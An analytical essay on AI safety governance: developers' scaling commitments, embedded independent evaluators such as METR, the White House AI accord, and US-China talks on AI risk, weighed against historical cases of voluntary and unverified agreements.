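In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

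Both clauses can reasonably be defended, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. But if every developer followed Anthropic's rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when the temptation to neglect safety is probably strongest. Each would also have to estimate its lead from rivals' published models, which may be well behind the ones they use internally. A promise to pause if competitors paused too would give those competitors more reason to pause, but the developer making it would need some way to find out whether they had.

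The promise to admit outsiders has gone further. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In October Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic presents this as a way to be accountable for safety work that it can't fully describe, because some details would help malicious actors and other details, such as how much computing it uses, are commercially sensitive.

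Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

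These rights matter because evaluators and developers had disagreed about them. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more open. The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with significant other business with a developer should evaluate it.

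OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Reciprocity fairly often weakens this way, when one side responds to the other's step with a smaller one.

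Embedded evaluators partly restore outside verification. METR neither develops AI models nor funds the companies, and it can see things that a competitor or a satellite can't. For now it assesses each company's own account of its risks, because Anthropic and OpenAI have no joint limit for it to check. If they agreed on one, METR could in principle confirm that both were below it without telling either how the other trains its models. But it could not penalize either company, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

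### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six American companies signed on 29 September calls for four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should test whether this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should assess it too. An independent committee of the company's board should receive both sets of reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

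The third layer restores an outside check, but each company picks its own auditor. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies that had done quite different things. A report that goes to the board might improve safety inside the company without reassuring its competitors, who may never read it. METR's published findings would be more useful for reassuring them.

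*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores an auditor therefore risks its reputation, and perhaps the president's favour. The auditor's findings might matter more if a buyer, insurer or regulator later based decisions on them.

### Washington and Beijing

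In September the United States and China agreed, with no outside check on either side, to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

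After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a more specific commitment. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second promise is much narrower, since most uses of AI in war fall well short of a major operation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes Xi's position in general terms, as a call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

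Neither government has announced a way to check the military promise, and it is hard to see how either could check it from outside. Satellites cannot detect an officer's approval. Even a signed record would not show whether the officer had considered the decision or had approved it along with hundreds of an AI system's other suggestions in an hour.

The incident channel requires less of each side. Harack and colleagues think agreements to share knowledge of AI risks can already be verified, within political limits, but that nobody could yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to emergencies in data centres. The two governments have therefore started with one of the easier subjects to verify. But a warning gets through only if one government knows about an incident and decides to report it, and the other answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's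 defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A joint inspection body looks unlikely soon. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days before he met Xi, his government restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies, and Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, either side may also be tempted to stop answering the incident channel.

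### Is an unverified promise better than none?

Defenders of unverified agreements emphasise speed. Liu (2026) notes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that governments and companies can write voluntary rules quickly and change them as the technology changes. Companies that help write the rules also have less reason to fight them. The president's order of June 2026, for instance, asks developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Congress has been much slower. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, has not reached a floor vote.

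Working together can also build trust. Officials who have exchanged warnings about small incidents will know whom to call about a serious one, and a company that has hosted an evaluator for a year may worry less about leaks. Public promises also give outsiders a standard for judging what a company does later. Mowshowitz could criticise OpenAI's November agreements because Altman had said in September what he would do.

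Voluntary frameworks sometimes become binding. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards body, published voluntary guidance on cybersecurity. Two years later, the inspectors general who audit federal agencies began to organise their annual reviews around it. In 2017 a presidential order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the guidance, and Liu writes that those with poor results risked losing part of their technology budgets. Agencies took the guidance seriously once auditors checked how they applied it and funding depended on the results. The Obama administration's voluntary privacy principles of 2012 were not backed by similar audits or funding consequences. In 2015 the administration drafted a law to make them enforceable, but no member of Congress sponsored it.

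The main objection is that an unverified agreement may restrain only those who comply. Suppose a careful developer would finish a powerful new model in 12 months and a careless one in 14. Both promise to spend three extra months on safety tests, but only the careful one does. It now finishes in 15 months, one month after the careless developer, whereas without the agreement it would have finished first.

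Governments can exploit trust when nobody verifies an agreement, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

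The United States probably gave up little by complying, because it had already decided that it could do without these weapons. A leading AI developer that stopped training new models would give up much more. An unverified promise is therefore less dangerous when an honest party loses little by keeping it, even if its rivals cheat. A promise to protect model weights from theft is one example, although a sensible developer would probably protect them anyway.
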